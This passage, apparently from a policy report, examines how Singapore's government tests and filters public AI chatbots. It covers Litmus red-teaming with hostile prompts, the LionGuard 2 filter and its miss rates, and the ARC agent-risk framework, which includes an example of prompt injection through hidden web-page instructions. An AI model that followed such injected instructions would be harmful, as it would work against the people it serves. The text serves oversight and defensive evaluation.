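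It is not obvious how this fits with GovTech owning more products. In June, Goh said GovTech's evolution was meant to turn other agencies into "stronger product owners". A month later, Chng wrote that GovTech itself must own and run products, and that "accountability for our core systems now sits with us". These statements are compatible if GovTech owns what every agency shares, such as Singpass and Pair, and each agency owns what only it uses, such as CLAIR. However, neither Goh nor Chng made that distinction, and it leaves unclear who would own an application that GovTech's engineers build for a single agency.

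## Testing and safeguarding government AI, and who is responsible for each part

The agency that deploys a government chatbot has to manage its risks, even if someone else built it. In August 2026, MDDI told Parliament that agencies assess the risks of their own AI projects and "must implement appropriate safeguards and human oversight" (MDDI, 2026). They do this under government-wide requirements for procurement, governance and security. The table covers a public-facing chatbot, such as Chat.Gov.SG, from the first risk assessment to daily use.

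| Step | Rule or tool | Who owns it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks | Circulars on large language models, the systems behind chatbots | MDDI writes them; the agency does the assessment | Presumably |
| Protect the data | Safeguards that match the sensitivity of the data | The Government sets them; the agency and its vendors apply them | Yes |
| Design the chatbot | Responsible AI Playbook | GovTech | No |
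| Secure it | Guidelines on securing AI systems | CSA | Guidance |
| Test it before release | Safety testing, for which GovTech offers Litmus | The agency, with GovTech's service | Testing yes, Litmus apparently not |
| Filter messages in use | Sentinel | GovTech | Apparently not |
| Monitor and review | Human oversight | The agency | Yes |

The Government clearly requires some testing. MDDI (2026) said in May that AI tools for public officers undergo safety and accuracy testing before deployment, and CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) refers to government requirements for chatbots before release. It is less clear whether agencies must use GovTech's tools. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) says agencies "can" test with Litmus and apply Sentinel, which suggests that using them is optional, though internal instructions could be stricter.

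GovTech's *Responsible AI Playbook* advises developers on how to test an application's output, add guardrails and check for bias. It refers readers to MDDI's circulars for broader governance and to CSA's guidelines for security.

### Data rules and the two data laws

An agency has to decide early what data the chatbot will handle, because this limits which models it can use. MDDI set out the rules in January 2024 in *MCI's response to PQ on Regulations on Input Prompts*. Highly sensitive applications and data stay off the internet. For sensitive data, an agency may adapt an open-source model but must run it on government computers. For less sensitive data, it can use a company's model under a contract that limits what the company keeps or uses for training. MDDI (2026) confirmed in July that this approach still applies and that the safeguards are mandatory.

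The Public Sector (Governance) Act (PSGA) governs how public agencies share data, while the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) covers private organisations. The public sector's standards are sometimes stricter, according to Malay Mail (2025).

Since 2018, the PSGA has let agencies share data with each other for seven public purposes, according to gov.sg's *What is the Public Sector (Governance) Act (PSGA) (Amendment) Bill?* (2026). On 12 January 2026, Parliament passed amendments that extend this sharing to outside partners. Lee (2026), in *Bill on sharing of citizen data passed in Parliament*, reports that these partners include social service agencies, community partners and self-help groups, and that MPs called for safeguards and transparency. Jasmin Lau told MPs that sharing would need a valid purpose that serves a genuine public need, according to Petir, the ruling party's website.

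If a ministry wants a charity's caseworkers to use an AI tool with the ministry's records, the amended PSGA would govern the ministry's decision to share the records, and the PDPA would presumably govern what the charity does with them. Neither law covers whether the tool's answers are safe, so the ministry still needs to test it.

### How Litmus tests a chatbot

Litmus sends a chatbot risky or hostile messages and measures how often it responds safely. The method comes from a GovTech pilot on two public-facing chatbots, described in *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025). The team tested each chatbot as a whole, by messaging it as a user would, because a model that is safe on its own can become less safe once developers add instructions and documents.

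The team first chose three types of harm to test for: undesirable content, such as hate speech; specialised medical, legal or financial advice, which people may trust too readily when it comes from a government chatbot; and political content, because the public service is supposed to be apolitical. An agency can leave out tests that don't suit its chatbot, such as the medical tests for a biology tutor, which has to discuss medical subjects.

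Next the team wrote 1,600 basic prompts and applied attack templates to them to produce 33,600 harder ones. A second language model then judged whether the chatbot had refused each prompt. The safety score is the percentage of responses that were safe.

Goh and colleagues set no pass mark. They argue that acceptable risk depends on the application, and that a chatbot with a poor score may still be fit for release if, for example, users have to log in. Someone at the agency therefore has to decide what is safe enough, using the evidence from Litmus.

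The method has limits that matter for a service like Chat.Gov.SG. It tests simple or common attacks that a reasonably knowledgeable user might try, but not attacks by a determined expert. In 2025 the team had yet to add longer conversations and prompts in several languages. Because the score rewards refusals, a chatbot that refused every question would get full marks. The test would not detect a chatbot's failure to mention a support scheme.

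One test in GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark* checks whether models decline to answer questions about government policies, such as immigration and health insurance, when the answer is not in the documents they have. But the benchmark compares models in set situations, so an agency would still have to check its own chatbot's answers.

### Sentinel and LionGuard 2

Litmus finds weaknesses before release, and Sentinel is meant to limit the damage afterwards. GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* (2026) describes Sentinel as a collection of filters for unsafe or irrelevant content. A filter can check a user's message before the model receives it and the model's answer before the user sees it.

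One of these filters, LionGuard 2, is designed for the way Singaporeans write, which often mixes English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in the same sentence. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe using an OpenAI model to turn each message into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A much smaller program, which the team trained, uses these numbers to estimate whether the message is unsafe and whether it belongs to any of six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct.

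The team trained this program on 26,207 texts, including 20,333 comments from Singaporean forums. The main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of harmful messages a filter catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and has a maximum of 100. Training on the local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone.

Retraining takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor, so GovTech can easily update the filter as slang changes. It may also have to retrain the filter whenever OpenAI changes its model. Relying on a foreign vendor raises questions about data too. In April 2026 Andre Low asked whether foreign vendors' AI platforms may process citizens' data, and how Singapore would stop a foreign government from demanding it. MDDI (2026) replied that the Government uses international vendors and has comprehensive safeguards.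 Under the 2024 rules, a chatbot that handles sensitive data seems to need a version of the filter that runs entirely on government computers.

### RabakBench and what the scores mean

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, a test set for comparing how filters handle local language. It has 5,364 texts, made up of 1,341 in Singlish and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Some texts are forum comments or rewritten versions of them. Others come from an AI system that looked for messages existing filters would misjudge. The researchers compared the judgements of three language models with those of six people on 50 examples, then had the models label every text by majority vote.

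Singlish is hard for filters to classify partly because people exaggerate. Someone who talks about jumping onto the train track is usually just frustrated, but most filters treat the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm. Of the 13 filters that Chua and colleagues tested, Amazon's had the lowest average F1 (21.5) and Qwen3Guard, an open model, had the highest (82.3).

LionGuard 2 was not among the 13, but Tan and colleagues separately report that it scored 88.1 for Singlish and 66.6 for Tamil on RabakBench. It scored 87.8 and 78.4 for Chinese and Malay, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language. Thian's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* gives the higher score for Chinese. Qwen3Guard scored 79.0 for Singlish and 83.3 for Tamil, so it may be the better choice for a service with many Tamil-speaking users.

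The comparison with older filters probably makes LionGuard 2 look better than it is. The same four researchers wrote both papers, and the same three language models labelled the filter's training texts and the test set. If those models mislabel a Singlish phrase, the filter learns the mistake and the test counts it as correct. The team also included test messages because filters from companies such as OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft had misclassified them, which puts those filters at a disadvantage.

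*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a rival test set for Southeast Asian languages, raises another criticism. RabakBench's texts come from forums, so they mostly resemble people talking to each other rather than to a chatbot. Chua and colleagues rewrote some comments as questions or commands, but this only partly solves the problem.

A smaller test by native speakers is better evidence because people wrote and labelled the messages. LionGuard 2 judged 85.5 per cent of the Chinese messages correctly and 79.5 per cent of the Malay ones, but only 40.7 per cent of the Tamil ones. Across all 391 messages it scored 70.6 per cent, slightly behind Microsoft's filter at 72.6 per cent. Its Tamil result was worse than that of a filter that blocked everything, which would have been right two-thirds of the time because 72 of the 108 Tamil messages were unsafe. LionGuard 2 got 64 Tamil messages wrong, and only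 36 were harmless, so it must have missed at least 28 unsafe ones. GovTech has since released LionGuard 2.1, which may do better.

LionGuard 2 scored 73.7 on SORRY-Bench, a general English test that contains only unsafe prompts. Tan and colleagues treat this score as the percentage of prompts it caught. At that rate, it would miss 2,630 of every 10,000 harmful messages sent to a service. If 73.7 is instead an F1 score calculated in the usual way, LionGuard 2 caught only about 58 per cent and would miss about 4,200. The result is still good by the standards of the field, since the next best filter scored 62.5.

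A missed message does not always lead to a harmful answer, since the model may refuse to respond or a filter may block the answer. But an agency that relied on LionGuard 2 alone would be taking a large risk. Tan and colleagues recommend human oversight where the stakes are high.

### Human review and AI agents

GovTech says that people retain oversight of all AI-assisted decisions that affect citizens. This rule is clear for a benefits assessment but less clear for a chatbot that only gives information, where oversight would have to mean something like reading a sample of conversations and following up complaints. When an officer uses AI to draft a reply to a resident, MDDI holds the officer responsible for the reply.

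Human review is harder with AI agents because they can act on a mistake before anyone notices it. MDDI has warned that such mistakes can have "cascading consequences". In October 2025, Low asked about plans to regulate agents, including by legislation. MDDI (2025) answered that existing rules apply to agents and that it was reviewing how to strengthen those rules.

GovTech's main guidance on the subject is the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, written by Shaun Khoo and Jessica Foo of GovTech with Roy Ka-Wei Lee of the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Their 2025 paper, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, starts from what an agent can do, such as search the internet, run code or make payments. It lists known risks from each ability and from the agent's parts and overall design, with technical controls for each risk. A few controls are essential for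 every system, while others are only for riskier ones.

Khoo and colleagues give the example of an imaginary company whose AI agent researches topics online. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page to trick the agent into following them, which is called prompt injection. They rate the impact of this risk at 4 out of 5 and its likelihood at 5. The company acts on risks that score at least 3 for impact and at least 4 for likelihood, so it has to deal with this one, for instance by filtering web pages before the agent reads them. Of 38 possible risks, 10 meet the threshold, and these lead to 17 controls.

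This approach is much more practical than a list of principles. Its weakness is that each organisation sets its own threshold, so one in a hurry could set it high and have little to do. Khoo and colleagues want a central team to check what developers declare, and they leave later research to test whether the risks and controls are the right ones.

GovTech is also building a registry that records who owns each AI agent and what it does, according to GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*. The Government will need one once every officer has an AI assistant, because an agency can hardly take responsibility for an agent if nobody knows who owns it.

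### The other bodies responsible for trust

GovTech's tools are for the Government's own applications. IMDA does the corresponding work for industry, which matches Action 13 of the strategy, on keeping regulation fit for purpose. IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission wrote the Model AI Governance Framework, national guidelines that GovTech turns into tools and procedures for agencies. IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, helps companies test their AI.

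AI testing for industry and for government is not strictly separate. Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, prompt injections* (2025) reports that Changi General Hospital, a public hospital, was among the users of the two bodies' testing scheme.

Action 14, on security and resilience, is closest to CSA's work. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, researches testing and evaluation. Healthcare, finance and law also have their own guidelines, so a hospital's chatbot has to meet the health sector's expectations as well as any general ones.

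Much of the guidance for companies is voluntary. MDDI calls IMDA's transparency guidelines for chatbots a "voluntary baseline", and in May 2026 the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would make the Government turn its voluntary framework for AI agents into enforceable standards (MDDI (2026)). A ministry's chatbot may therefore face more binding AI-specific rules than a shop's, though general laws such as the PDPA still apply to the shop.

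These roles met in a joint trial of AI agents that GovTech, IMDA, CSA and Google began in August 2025 and ran for about four months. The agents operated computers much as a person would, by reading the screen and clicking. CSA describes three uses:

- An agent checked government websites and found faults that the testers had planted, such as inactive pages and filler text.
- Agents ran large numbers of safety tests on chatbots in several languages, which saved manual work but produced some errors.
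- An agent guided applicants or social workers through complicated applications for social assistance.

CSA's summary does not identify which agency ran which trial, but the issues fall within the agencies' different fields. Testing chatbots before release is GovTech's work, and prompt injection, one of the main risks they found, is a security problem for CSA. The trials also led to the kind of guidance IMDA gives industry, which is that people should approve an agent's riskier actions in advance and can review reversible ones afterwards. The Government's framework for agents gained new case studies in May 2026, including one from GovTech, according to Tech Edition's *Singapore expands AI deployment efforts with OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and industry partners*.

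### Does GovTech check its own work?

GovTech builds AI applications, writes the advice on building them safely, and runs the services that test and filter them. An organisation in that position has reasons to judge its own products leniently. Even without bad faith, it may share the blind spots of the people who built them. The overlap between LionGuard 2 and RabakBench is a small example of this second problem.

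The arrangement has advantages, though. GovTech's testers know how government systems work, and developers can fix problems quickly when the testers are close by. GovTech also publishes a good deal of material that outsiders can check. Anyone can download and test LionGuard 2, and outside researchers have examined and criticised RabakBench. The LionGuard 2 paper includes the poor Tamil results, which the team could have left out to promote its product.

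But outsiders can read a published test without learning how a particular chatbot did on it. Goh and colleagues report that their pilot exposed risks early enough for developers to deal with them before release, but the main text of their paper gives neither chatbot's score. When the MP Saktiandi Supaat asked how many agencies had deployed generative AI and how the Government measured the risks, MDDI gave no number. It said that a count of systems would not meaningfully measure progress and that agencies assess their own deployments. Even if a count is a poor measure of progress, a public list would help outsiders see which systems to ask about.

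The Government's best reply is that the deploying agency is accountable, whoever did the testing. This is fairly convincing for a tool like CLAIR, because the accounting regulator has its own reasons to reject a bad product. It isn't convincing for Pair, because GovTech builds and operates the tool, owns the testing service and is also the accountable agency.

The other official bodies are not fully separate either. CSA and IMDA have their own staff and expertise, but they answer to the same ministry as GovTech, which helped develop Chat.Gov.SG. Outside partners can also have their own interests. For example, Google helped lead the trial of AI agents, which it sells.

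GovTech advises organisations to audit their AI systems regularly. For public-facing chatbots, an auditor from outside the ministry could rerun the Litmus tests and publish the overall scores, but withhold the prompts that would help attackers.
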